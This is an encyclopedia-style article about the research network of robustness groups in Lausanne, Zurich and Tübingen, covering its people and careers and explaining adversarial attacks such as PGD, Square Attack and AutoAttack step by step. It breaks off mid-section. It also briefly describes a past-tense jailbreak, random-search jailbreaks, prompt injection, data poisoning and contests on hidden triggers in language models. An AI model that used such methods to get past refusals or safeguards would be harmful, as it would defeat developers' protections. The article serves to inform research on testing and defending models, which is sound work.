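# The EPFL, ETH Zurich and Tübingen research network on machine learning robustness

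## Which research groups form the network, and what do they study?

The EPFL, ETH Zurich and Tübingen research network is an informal set of research groups that share people and papers on the robustness of machine learning. Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when its input changes, especially when somebody changes the input to make the model fail. EPFL, in Lausanne, and ETH Zurich are Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. Tübingen, a town in south-western Germany, has a university, a site of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a younger institute with its own group leaders.

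Since about 2019, researchers in Lausanne, Zurich and Tübingen have written papers together, hired one another's students and supervised some of them jointly. Their network has no charter, budget or membership list, and nobody runs it, so its members can only be identified from author lists and careers.

### How a model fails under attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Maksym Andriushchenko (2025), who leads one of the Tübingen groups, illustrated this in a September talk with a picture of a cat. An image classifier labelled the original picture "cat" with 92% confidence. After a tiny change to the pixels, the classifier labelled it "vending machine" with 99% confidence, so an operator could not have caught the error by discarding low-confidence predictions.

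Such a small change can do this because the attacker chooses it deliberately. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. An attacker who can inspect the model can calculate whether slightly increasing or decreasing each number would raise the wrong label's score. Shifting every number slightly in the direction that raises this score adds up about 150,000 small effects, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

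Language models have a similar weakness, except that the attacker edits words. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply anyway. In his talk, Andriushchenko discussed *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, a paper about a very simple jailbreak. A model that refuses to explain how to do something harmful may explain it if the user asks how people did it in the past, even though a human reader would see both as the same request.

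With the cat, "slightly" has a number attached, because one can measure how far the pixels moved. With the sentence there is no agreed measure. A claim about robustness therefore means little without a threat model: the stated limits on what an attacker may change, know and ask. For images, researchers usually write the first of those limits as a formula. Let x be the image, y its correct label, f the classifier and δ the change. The attacker wins by finding a δ for which

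f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where ε is the size of the permitted change and p fixes how to measure it. With p = ∞, no single number in the image may move by more than ε. With p = 2 the limit applies to the straight-line distance between the two images, and with p = 1 to the sum of all the changes. A further version, written l₀, restricts how many pixels the attacker may touch but not how drastically. A model can hold up well under one of these limits and badly under another. The machine learning group at the University of Tübingen accordingly has one attack for the p = 1 limit and another, Sparse-RS, for l₀ and for attackers who paint over a patch or a frame of the picture.

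For language models, the threat model depends more on where the attacker can intervene. A user can type a jailbreak directly. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will later read. In data poisoning, the attacker slips bad examples into the training data.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals and can do the number-by-number calculation described above, while a black-box attacker can only send in altered inputs and see the outputs. The University of Tübingen group reported that Square Attack, a black-box method by researchers in Tübingen and Lausanne, beat all the white-box attacks on one standard defended model for recognising handwritten digits. Since a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, this result shows that the white-box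 attacks of the time had missed adversarial examples that existed.

Robust accuracy, the field's main measure, is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 pictures right and an attack makes it get 35 of those wrong, its measured robust accuracy is 55%. A better attack might have changed 60, lowering the figure to 30%. Nobody can try every permitted change δ, so the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

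A defence can unintentionally make a model seem more robust than it is. For example, rounding pixel values before they reach the classifier disrupts the calculation that a standard white-box attack uses to choose how to change the image. The attack then fails, even though adversarial examples still exist. An adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence being tested, gets around this by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation. The Tübingen group showed how common the problem was by running AutoAttack, its automated set of four attacks, on more than 40 defended models. All of them were less robust than their original evaluations had suggested.

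Certification means finding a mathematical proof that no permitted change to a given input can alter the model's answer. Robust accuracy is at least the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof, and at most the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. Groups in Zurich and Tübingen work on both certification and attacks.

### The groups in each city

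In Lausanne, Nicolas Flammarion leads EPFL's Theory of Machine Learning lab, which works where machine learning, statistics and optimisation meet. He was promoted to associate professor in May 2026 (ETH Board, *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL*, 2026), although his staff page, EPFL's *Nicolas Flammarion*, still lists him as a tenure-track assistant professor. According to EPFL's notice of the promotion (2026), he aims to give language models a solid scientific basis in order to make them cheaper to run, more secure and more reliable. His research on robustness is part of that programme.

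ETH Zurich has two groups, both in computer science. Florian Tramèr, an assistant professor according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Florian Tramer*, leads the Secure and Private AI Lab, or SPY Lab. Drawing on his background in computer security and cryptography, the lab designs attacks that test a system's worst-case performance, and uses the results to improve the system. Its public code includes AgentDojo, an environment for testing attacks and defences on AI agents, and projects on poisoned training feedback and on misleading evaluations of privacy defences.

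Martin Vechev, a professor of computer science, heads the other Zurich group, the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab. The lab covers a much wider range of subjects, with a stated emphasis on trustworthy language models. Its list includes robustness certification, watermarks for generated content, coding agents, AI regulation and quantum computing.

Matthias Hein is the Bosch endowed Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Tübingen. According to the university's *Matthias Hein*, his interests are making machine learning robust, safe and explainable and giving it theoretical foundations. His group has built more of the standard tools for attacking image classifiers than any other group in the network, and it is one of the groups behind RobustBench, a public ranking of defences.

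The other four Tübingen leaders hold posts at both the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and MPI-IS. Wieland Brendel, who has been there longest, became a group leader at MPI-IS in May 2022 and a fellow of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in September 2023. His group wants to build machine vision that works as human vision does, and treats adversarial examples as a symptom of a deeper fault. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Robust Machine Learning* attributes this fault to shortcut learning, in which a network learns whatever statistical patterns suffice for its task and misses the causal structure behind them. If this is right, defending against individual attacks does not fix the underlying fault.

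Jonas Geiping's group on safety- and efficiency-aligned learning started in October 2023, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Research Overview*. Geiping works on data poisoning, watermarks and attacks on language models. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, he also asks whether it is ever possible to make these models "safe", and how to define the word.

The two newest groups started in autumn 2025. The Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen* gave 1 September as the start date for Andriushchenko's AI Safety and Alignment group and 1 October for Sahar Abdelnabi's group, COMPASS. Andriushchenko's group studies the alignment of autonomous AI agents and the evaluation of frontier models. An old biography in the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment* still lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at EPFL,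 but Science Media Center Germany's *Maksym Andriushchenko, Ph.D* lists him as head of the Tübingen group in connection with a July 2026 statement.

Abdelnabi works on the security of agents, including systems of cooperating agents. She came from Microsoft, where she worked on AI vulnerabilities. Her best-known research is on indirect prompt injection, and standards bodies such as the US agency NIST have taken it up, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Sahar Abdelnabi*.

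### Who is central, and who only touches the network

This section treats shared authorship, career moves between groups and joint supervision of students as evidence that a group belongs to the network. All three leave a public record and take up a good deal of the participants' time. A group is central if it has repeated ties on robustness that reach another of the three cities, and peripheral if its ties stay within its own city or concern other subjects.

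The test for membership in the network is deliberately narrow. Vechev and Tramèr both advise Invariant Labs, a company from Vechev's lab that works on securing AI agents, but advising the same company does not show that two groups do research together. Sharing a funder does not show this either. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences has Hein, Tramèr and Andriushchenko in the same programme on trustworthy AI, but its entries *Matthias Hein* and *Florian Tramèr* are separate, each under the researcher's own university. Working on robustness in one of the three cities is also not enough. Fan Yang, whom the ETH Board promoted to associate professor at ETH Zurich in the same round as Flammarion, studies why models fail on new data, but she would still need a qualifying tie to be included in the network.

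By this test, Hein's and Flammarion's groups are central. They published Square Attack together in 2020 and another joint paper in 2023, though the later paper is about why trained networks generalise, not attacks. Andriushchenko connects the two groups. He was a master's student with Hein, completed his doctorate with Flammarion in 2024, and then returned to Tübingen to lead his own group. These ties make his group central too, almost from its start.

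Andriushchenko and Francesco Croce, then Hein's doctoral student, also co-wrote both joint papers. The link between the two professors may therefore be due as much to these two junior researchers as to any plan of the professors' own, and such a link can end when people graduate.

Tramèr's SPY Lab is also central. Its ties to Lausanne come from work on language models, and it had no part in the early work on image classifiers. In 2024 Tramèr, Flammarion and Andriushchenko helped write JailbreakBench, a benchmark for jailbreaks, and the report on a contest that SPY Lab ran to find hidden triggers in language models.

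Geiping's group is a borderline case. The University of Tübingen's *Prof. Dr. Matthias Hein* lists a student assistant whom Hein and Geiping supervise together, and Geiping and Andriushchenko both advise Alexander Panfilov, a doctoral student who works on jailbreaks. These ties concern robustness, but they are between people who already work in Tübingen. Abdelnabi's position is harder to judge. She trained at Saarland University and the nearby CISPA research centre, then worked for Microsoft in Cambridge, so no career move links her to Lausanne or Zurich. Her group started only in October 2025 and has had time for few joint papers. For now, both groups are connected to the network through their colleagues in Tübingen.

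Brendel, by contrast, has ties across the border, but they involve other subjects. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *Jana Zeller*, he supervises Zeller, a doctoral student, jointly with Ryan Cotterell of ETH Zurich, who leads none of the groups described here. ML Anthology's page *Brendel, Wieland* lists a 2025 paper he wrote with Julia Vogt, also of ETH, about recovering the hidden factors that generated a set of data, not about attacks.

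Zeller's doctorate is part of the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems, the closest thing the network has to a formal body. The centre's doctoral students have one supervisor in Zurich and one at a Max Planck institute. It had 64 faculty members when the ELLIS Institute Tübingen became an associated partner in December 2025. Most of them are outside the network, because the centre covers learning systems of every kind. The centre is a venture of ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Society, without EPFL, so it does not include Flammarion's lab, one of the network's central groups.

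Of the eight groups, Vechev's has the weakest claim to belong to the network. None of the other seven leaders co-wrote any of the four recent papers that his SRI Lab features. Vechev is last author on all four, the usual place for the head of a group. Four papers are a small sample from a lab that presented eight at a single conference in 2026. But the lab's visible connections to the network are through Tramèr, who is in the same department, and a large group with its own students and companies has less need of partners in Lausanne or Tübingen.

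## How have researchers moved between Lausanne, Zurich and Tübingen?

Andriushchenko and Croce, the two researchers who connect Hein's group with Flammarion's, first worked together in Saarbrücken, Germany, where Hein was then a professor at Saarland University. An old staff page for his group, Saarland University's *People*, lists Croce as a doctoral student and Andriushchenko as a research assistant.

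Hein had come to Saarbrücken from Tübingen, where, according to his biography, he finished a physics degree in 2002 and worked until 2007 in Bernhard Schölkopf's group, now part of MPI-IS. He then spent eleven years at Saarland University, rising from assistant to full professor, and returned to Tübingen on 1 May 2018. The engineering company Bosch had endowed his new chair with 5.5 million euros, according to Cyber Valley's *Top researcher appointed Bosch-endowed chair*.

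Both junior researchers followed him. Croce began his doctorate in September 2017, according to his CV, and was in the Tübingen group from 2018, according to *Meet our Alumnus*, the Tübingen AI Center's interview with him. Both dates can be right if he spent his first months in Saarbrücken. Andriushchenko split his master's degree between the universities in Saarbrücken and Tübingen.

Their first joint paper, with Hein, appeared in 2019 and was about certifying ReLU networks. These common networks divide the space of possible images into many regions and apply a linear formula within each. Inside a single region, one can calculate exactly how far an image is from the point where its label changes. The three researchers trained networks to have larger regions around the training images and label boundaries further away, so that they could prove that bigger changes to an image would not change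 its label. By the time the paper came out, Hein was in Tübingen and Andriushchenko was about to leave for Lausanne.

### Nine careers across the three cities

The table shows nine people who studied or worked in at least two of the three cities. An arrow marks a move, and a dash marks a doctorate or post that someone held in two cities at once.

| Researcher | Career | Cities | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
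| Maksym Andriushchenko | Master's with Hein; EPFL doctorate with Flammarion, about 2019 to 2024; EPFL postdoc; group leader in Tübingen from September 2025 | Tübingen → Lausanne → Tübingen | Attacks on image classifiers, then on language models |
| Francesco Croce | Doctorate with Hein, September 2017 to September 2023; EPFL postdoc with Flammarion from October 2023; now assistant professor at Aalto University and principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Finland | Tübingen → Lausanne | Attacks on image classifiers, then also on language models |
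| Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli | EPFL master's, 2014; EPFL doctorate, 2014 to 2019; ETH postdoc, 2019 to 2021; then lecturer at Imperial College London | Lausanne → Zurich | Attacks on image classifiers |
| Florian Tramèr | EPFL bachelor's, 2009 to 2012, and master's, 2013 to 2015; Stanford doctorate, 2016 to 2021; Google in Zurich, 2021 to 2022; ETH assistant professor from 2022 | Lausanne → Zurich | Security and privacy of machine learning |
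| Edoardo Debenedetti | EPFL master's; ETH doctorate with Tramèr from about 2022 | Lausanne → Zurich | Security of AI agents |
| Steffen Schneider | Doctorate with groups in Tübingen and at EPFL from 2019; now group leader at Helmholtz AI in Munich | Tübingen – Lausanne | Adaptation in brains and machines |
| Zhijing Jin | Doctorate with MPI-IS and ETH, 2021 to 2023; now assistant professor at the University of Toronto | Tübingen – Zurich | Language models and causality |
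| Andrii Zadaianchuk | Master's in Tübingen; doctorate with supervisors in Tübingen and at ETH; then postdoc in Amsterdam | Tübingen – Zurich | Machine learning outside robustness |
| Maximilian Dax | MPI-IS doctorate; postdoc at ETH and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen; group leader in Tübingen from September 2025 | Tübingen – Zurich | Machine learning for science |

### From Tübingen to Lausanne and back

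Andriushchenko brought an existing collaboration to Lausanne. He presented his thesis, *Understanding generalization and robustness in modern deep learning* (Andriushchenko, 2024), on 24 May 2024. In it he thanked Flammarion for guidance through a "five-year long" doctorate, so he must have arrived around the middle of 2019. By about the end of that year, Andriushchenko, Croce, Flammarion and Hein had released the first version of Square Attack. Publishing with both his new supervisor, Flammarion, and his old one, Hein, within months would have been hard without Croce, who was still in Hein's group.

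Croce's publication list has four later papers that he and Andriushchenko wrote with both Hein and Flammarion: Square Attack, its relative Sparse-RS, RobustBench, and the 2023 paper on why trained networks generalise.

Andriushchenko's thesis in Lausanne included this joint work. EPFL (2025) describes the black-box attacks and RobustBench as part of the thesis, alongside his research on training methods. Some of that research concerned catastrophic overfitting, in which a form of defensive training that takes little compute suddenly stops protecting a model against stronger attacks. When he received a prize for the thesis, Andriushchenko thanked Flammarion and Hein for shaping his taste in research.

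Croce made the same move in October 2023. His list of papers, which runs to early 2025, has none by Hein and Flammarion together after that date. Of his twelve papers from 2024 and 2025, he wrote five with Hein, all about vision models or models that combine images with text, and seven with Flammarion, most of them about language models.

There are two plausible reasons for this split. The professors' interests had diverged, so fewer projects suited both. Also, while Croce was in Tübingen and Andriushchenko in Lausanne, their joint papers naturally involved both supervisors. Once both worked for Flammarion, they could write papers together without involving Hein.

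The pair also kept using random search after they moved. Square Attack uses this method to try a random change to the image, keep the change if it brings the model closer to an error, and then try another. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion later used random search to jailbreak language models, changing pieces of text instead of squares of pixels. The method is easy to adapt from images to text because it needs only a score that shows whether the last change helped.

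Students were also part of this exchange, though most did not change universities. In Tübingen, Croce supervised Naman Singh, a master's student who contributed to Sparse-RS. Singh then became Hein's doctoral student and kept writing papers with Croce after Croce left. In Lausanne, Croce, Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote a paper with Hao Zhao, an EPFL master's student, about choosing examples to train a language model to follow instructions. After two years at EPFL, Croce moved to Finland. He told the Tübingen AI Center that he tries to recreate the atmosphere of Hein's group in his own group there.

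Andriushchenko's return to Tübingen in September 2025 is the only move in the table from Lausanne to Tübingen. It gave Geiping's student Panfilov a second adviser around the third year of his doctorate.

Researchers have moved between Tübingen and Lausanne in both directions, but the evidence is three moves by two people. Andriushchenko, the only one who moved from Lausanne to Tübingen, had already studied in Tübingen. He is only one of five doctoral graduates whom EPFL lists as supervised by Flammarion.

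Eight researchers left Hein's group between 2019 and 2025, according to the University of Tübingen. Croce went to EPFL, and none of the other seven now has a post at EPFL or ETH. The university also lists 29 former master's students, going back to the group's years in Saarbrücken. Three of them started doctorates at EPFL: Nikolaos Arvanitopoulos, Young-Jun Ko and, later, Andriushchenko. Three others went to the University of Chicago and three to Darmstadt, so Lausanne was one of several usual destinations for Hein's students. Andriushchenko stood out because he kept working with his former colleagues in the group.

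Schneider's doctorate also links the two cities, though more loosely. He split it between the group of Tübingen professor Matthias Bethge, where Brendel had been a postdoc, and the Mathis Lab, a neuroscience group now at EPFL. According to the Mathis Lab, he was there from 2019 to 2024. ELLIS's *Steffen Schneider* describes a plan to compare how brains and machine learning models adapt when conditions change. This is robustness in a broad sense, but the research does not deliberately try to make models fail. Neither Hein nor Flammarion supervised the project.

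### From Lausanne to Zurich

The three people in the table who moved from Lausanne to Zurich have less in common than Andriushchenko and Croce do. They came from different laboratories, and two of them left before Flammarion's group could have influenced them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli was already well known for attacks on image classifiers when he moved. During his EPFL doctorate he co-wrote two widely used papers, *DeepFool* (2016) and *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). DeepFool estimates the smallest change to an image that changes a classifier's answer. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the classifier when added to almost any image. His supervisor was Pascal Frossard, whose laboratory is not one of the eight groups in the network. Lausanne therefore had a tradition of research on adversarial examples before Andriushchenko arrived.

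Moosavi-Dezfooli had at least one contact in Zurich by the time he moved there. The title page of his thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (November 2019), lists Andreas Krause, an ETH professor, as an examiner. Imperial College London's *Dr Seyed Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli* lists him as a postdoc at ETH's Institute for Machine Learning from the same year. He kept up his ties with Lausanne, and in 2021 published a survey of adversarial robustness with Guillermo Ortiz-Jiménez, a doctoral student of Frossard's. He left for London that year. Tramèr started at ETH in 2022, so neither recruited nor trained the other.

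Not every student who left Lausanne to work with robustness specialists went to Zurich or Tübingen. Ortiz-Jiménez, who also wrote an EPFL thesis on robustness under Frossard, went to Philip Torr's group in Oxford for his exchange abroad. He chose Oxford for the strength of its robustness researchers, according to ELLIS's *A geometric look to understand generalization and robustness of deep learning*.

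Tramèr's connection with Lausanne is mainly through his studies. According to his CV, he took two degrees at EPFL and stayed on as a scientific assistant until 2016. Flammarion was in Paris, where he finished his doctorate in 2017. Tramèr worked instead with Serge Vaudenay on cryptography and with Jean-Pierre Hubaux, who supervised his master's thesis on fairness in algorithms. His papers from this period include one on how an attacker could tell whether a person's DNA is in a shared genetic database. EPFL's *IC Alumnus Florian Tramèr in WIRED* (2016), about the magazine's coverage of research on stealing machine learning models, describes him as a former member of Hubaux's laboratory.

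He therefore left Lausanne trained in security and privacy, but had not yet written papers with any of the co-authors who now connect EPFL to the network. He spent five of the next six years at Stanford before taking up his post at ETH. Much of his professional circle is outside the network. Nicholas Carlini, an American security researcher, has co-authored more than thirty of his conference papers. Flammarion has co-authored one, JailbreakBench, and the report on SPY Lab's contest.

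Debenedetti's move most resembles Andriushchenko's. As a master's student at EPFL, he worked on RobustBench for a semester project and became one of its four joint first authors, with Croce, Andriushchenko and Vikash Sehwag. He then joined Tramèr's group in Zurich. In 2024 he was again a joint first author, this time of JailbreakBench. That benchmark had twelve authors, including five of RobustBench's eight (Debenedetti, Croce, Andriushchenko, Sehwag and Flammarion) but not Hein.

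Debenedetti may have moved for reasons that had little to do with robustness. In the EPFL interview *CYBER-DEFENCE FELLOWSHIPS*, he recalled that he was already thinking of a doctorate "at a Swiss university" during his master's. EPFL and ETH are the obvious pair for that plan, and students in many fields move between them, so a few such moves would be likely even if the two institutes had no shared interest in robustness. By 2026 he was finishing the doctorate while working for a company.

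Researchers in Lausanne and Zurich have also worked together without moving. While a postdoc at EPFL, Croce took first place in SPY Lab's contest on hidden triggers and then helped write the report on it. None of the nine people in the table moved from Zurich to Lausanne.

### Is the link between Zurich and Tübingen thinner?

Across all subjects, Zurich and Tübingen have the most organised exchange of the three pairs of cities. Students at the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems must spend twelve months at their second location, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Doctoral programs*. All enrol at ETH and receive its degree, even those who do most of their research in Tübingen. Lausanne has no equivalent arrangement with either city.

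However, few of the people who take this route work on attacks. Zadaianchuk's doctorate at the centre, supervised by Georg Martius in Tübingen and Fan (Fanny) Yang in Zurich, was on neither attacks nor defences. Zeller, whom Brendel and Cotterell supervise, studies visual reasoning. Dax, who moved in both directions without going through the centre, develops methods for analysing gravitational waves, as the Tübingen AI Center reported when he became a group leader.

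Jin's work comes closest to robustness. Schölkopf was her main supervisor at MPI-IS and Mrinmaya Sachan her second at ETH, where she began an exchange in January 2023, according to ELLIS's *The intersection of causality and NLP*. ELLIS had put her in touch with Sachan. In ELLIS's *Beyond the Thesis with Zhijing Jin* (2025), she said that Schölkopf worked with her on cause and effect while Sachan guided the research on language. Neither supervisor leads a group in the network. Her aim was to make language models more reliable by teaching them to reason about causes, and she has since worked on how further training can make a language model easier to attack. She now teaches in Canada and has kept a research post at a Max Planck institute, according to the University of Toronto's *Zhijing Jin*.

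Brendel, who has worked on adversarial examples for years, has not moved between the three cities. Every post he has held since his doctorate in Paris has been in Tübingen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Wieland Brendel*.

The link is weaker when measured by careers in robustness. No one in the table moved between Hein's, Brendel's or Geiping's group and either of the two Zurich groups. According to Hein's records, none of his former master's students went to ETH for a first position.

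Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Aleksander Madry wrote a 2020 paper on adaptive attacks. In 2022 Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini wrote another with Roland Zimmermann, on testing defences. The second paper includes a way to check whether an attack is strong enough. The tester modifies the defended model so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then runs the attack on it. If the attack finds none, it is too weak, and its failure against the original model is not evidence that the model is robust.

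These papers link Brendel to Tramèr through work on robustness, which connects him more closely to the network than his joint supervision on other subjects suggests. Because Tramèr was still at Stanford in 2020, only the 2022 paper joined researchers in Tübingen and Zurich, so the papers do not yet show repeated collaboration between the two cities.

Two more ties formed because researchers moved to Tübingen from elsewhere. In 2024, before moving to Tübingen, Abdelnabi worked with Tramèr, Debenedetti and others on a paper about a contest in which teams tried to extract secrets from language models that other teams had defended. Andriushchenko wrote his papers with Tramèr while at EPFL. Both had therefore already worked with the Zurich lab when they started their Tübingen groups in autumn 2025.

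The ranking of the three links depends on very few people. Only five specialists in attacks have moved, two between Tübingen and Lausanne and three from Lausanne to Zurich. Andriushchenko is the only person in the table who went from Lausanne to Tübingen. The ranking also depends on how long the groups have existed. Tramèr's group started only in 2022, and its first doctoral students are just finishing. If one of them took a post with Hein or Andriushchenko, it would be the first direct move in robustness between Zurich and Tübingen.

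## How do the attacks developed in Tübingen and Lausanne test an image classifier?

Many defences published around 2018 to 2020 looked robust only because their designers had tested them with weak attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommended that designers test every finished defence with an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that almost no defence papers included such an attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Designers were still poor at breaking their own defences, so Hein's and Flammarion's groups developed attacks that run the same way on every model and leave the tester almost nothing to adjust.

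### Why the usual attack fails

Most evaluations at the time relied on projected gradient descent, or PGD. A classifier gives every class a raw score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that rises as the model does worse on the correct class, and calculates its gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every number in the image. Under the p = ∞ limit, each round of the attack then computes

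xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign ∇L(xₖ)).

Here xₖ is the image after k rounds, L is the loss and η is the step size. P moves any value that is further than ε from the original back to that limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. With a step of two levels, a pixel value that starts at 100 can go to 102 and then 104, but never above 108 or below 92.

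Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to the loss and the step size. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. If q is that probability and z the correct class's logit, and qᵢ and zᵢ are the same quantities for each wrong class, the gradient is

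∇L = −(1 − q)∇z + Σ qᵢ∇zᵢ.

When the model is almost certain of the right answer, q is close to 1 and every qᵢ is close to 0, so the whole gradient is close to 0. This version of PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so it can still use a very small one. But if a slope is so small that the computer rounds it to exactly zero, it has no sign, and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged.

A model with very large logits therefore resists PGD without being robust. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, where the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and PGD had very little success. They divided all the model's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. The model's predictions stayed the same, because division doesn't change which class scores highest, but PGD found many more adversarial examples.

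PGD's fixed step size is a problem because large steps overshoot and very small ones do not get far enough. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss usually stopped rising after a few rounds, so 1,000 rounds of PGD were not necessarily a stronger test than 50. The best step size also differed from model to model.

### Square Attack: searching without gradients

An attacker can avoid both problems by not using gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that needs only the model's score for each class. The attack tries to reduce the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. When the margin is negative, the model has misclassified the image.

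Under the p = ∞ limit, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel up or down by the full ε, at random.
2. Pick a random position for a square. Within it, reset the change in each colour channel to either +ε or −ε, again at random.
3. Submit the new image to the model and calculate the margin.
4. Keep the square if the margin fell. Otherwise go back to the previous image.
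5. Return to step 2, using smaller squares as the search goes on, until the model makes a mistake or the queries run out.

The squares start at 5% of the image's area, about 50 pixels across in a 224-by-224 image, and shrink so that later changes refine the coarse early ones. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 rounds and four more times by round 8,000, when the squares are three pixels across.

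The attack always changes values by the full ε because successful changes under this limit usually alter nearly every value by the maximum allowed. Trying smaller changes would only make the search longer.

The squares suit the way most image classifiers work. The first layer of a convolutional network slides small square filters across the picture, and a change can affect a filter's output most when it covers the whole area under the filter. For a given number of pixels, a square contains the most filter positions. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 positions of a 3 by 3 filter, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 3 by 12 strip contains 10.

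The four researchers tested these choices on ResNet-50, a common network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The full attack needed 73 queries on average. The average rose to 91 when random noise replaced the opening stripes, 93 when rectangles replaced the squares, and 339 when the same number of changed pixels were scattered across the image.

They also proved that a close variant of the search converges, but only for smooth functions and with no limit on the change. The proof guarantees only that the search approaches a point where the slope is nearly zero, which may not be an adversarial example. The evidence for Square Attack is therefore mainly experimental.

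The main comparison used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, three networks and a limit of 10,000 queries per picture. Square Attack needed an average of 197 queries against Inception v3, 73 against ResNet-50 and 31 against VGG-16. SignHunter, the next best attack by this measure, needed 471, 129 and 95, which is 1.8 to 3 times as many. Square Attack also failed less often, on at most 0.3% of the pictures. Its median against VGG-16 was one query, so the opening stripes alone were typically enough.

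The p = 2 limit applies to the combined change across all pixels, so the attack has to reduce the change in one square to increase it in another. Query counts are harder to compare under this limit because the averages include only successful attacks. Against Inception v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and a rival called SimBA averaged only 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the pictures, compared with 7.1% for Square Attack, so its average left out most of the hard pictures. On pictures where all three attacks in the comparison succeeded, Square Attack needed 352 queries and SimBA needed 647.

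Square Attack is also useful where a defence has made the gradients unreliable. One digit classifier, designed to resist p = ∞ attacks, had a robust accuracy of 79.6% against a single run of PGD with a p = 2 limit of 2.0, 59.8% against a hundred PGD runs from random starting points, and 16.7% against one run of Square Attack. On another digit classifier, 10,000 PGD restarts reduced robust accuracy to 4.1%, slightly lower than the 6.1% from one run of Square Attack, but took far more computation.

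### AutoAttack: four attacks in one test

When a classifier's gradients are reliable, an attack that uses them usually beats Square Attack. Croce and Hein therefore combined Square Attack with three white-box attacks and called the set AutoAttack.

Two of the three are versions of Auto-PGD, or APGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. The first step is 2ε, large enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. In a run of 100 rounds, APGD checks its progress after rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step was not halved at that check. After each halving, the search restarts from the best image so far. The search therefore covers a wide area at first and gradually narrows around the best result.

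The two versions differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy and the other the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which Croce and Hein designed so that the size of the logits would not matter. Let z be the correct class's logit, r the highest logit among the wrong classes, and a and b the largest and third-largest logits overall. Then

DLR = −(z − r) / (a − b).

While the model is right, this lies between −1 and 0. It becomes positive when the model is wrong.

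Suppose a model gives an image logits of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or −2/3. If the designer multiplies every logit by ten, the loss is −(50 − 30)/(50 − 20), which is still −2/3, and the attack proceeds as before. With cross-entropy, the same change raises the correct class's probability from about 83% to 99.9999998%, and the gradient shrinks several million-fold. If the designer multiplies the original logits by a hundred instead, the gradient is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero.

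Croce and Hein compared the new step rule and the new loss on 43 models. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.8%, and APGD reduced it to 54.0%. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%, so the loss mattered more on average than the step rule. An older loss that subtracts one logit from another was almost as effective on average, at 49.5%, but much less effective than DLR on some models.

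AutoAttack's final version uses a targeted form of DLR, which tries to push the model towards one particular wrong class. The attack targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 because that dataset has ten classes.

The third white-box attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, rather than the most damaging change within ε. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat, moves the image towards it and repeats. FAB also targets nine classes in turn. It uses the gradients of the logits, so it often works where PGD fails because the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

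An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. *Obfuscated Gradients* had recommended this kind of scoring. If, out of 100 images, one attack fools the model on images 1 to 40 and another on images 31 to 60, together they fool it on 60 images, compared with 40 for the first attack alone.

### What happened to the published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that always give the same answer to the same input. In all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. It fell by more than 10 percentage points in 13 models and by more than 30 in eight. The exception was 0.03 points higher than reported, and its designers had used a test that took far more computation, with 180 restarts of PGD. All nine models with a random component also did worse than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

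About half of the 49 models lost less than four points, so their designers had been roughly right, but the larger drops changed the models' ranking. The table lists five of the models, named after their designers. The first four classify CIFAR-10 pictures, and the last classifies digits. The model by Madry and colleagues, which was the usual point of comparison, used adversarial training, or training on adversarial examples.

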